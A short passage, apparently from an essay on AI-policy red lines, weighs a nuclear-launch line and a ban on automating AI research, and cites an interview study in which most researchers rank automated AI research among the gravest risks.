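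These lines may not be the ones that would reduce risk the most. The nuclear line would close off one possible route to catastrophe, but few governments seem eager to take that route, and AI could still shape the warnings and advice on which a president acts. Of the 25 researchers in the interview study, 20 put the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI, many because it would speed up all the others. A ban on automating AI research is among the least clear of the six lines, and the companies that would have to obey it have the strongest reasons not to.
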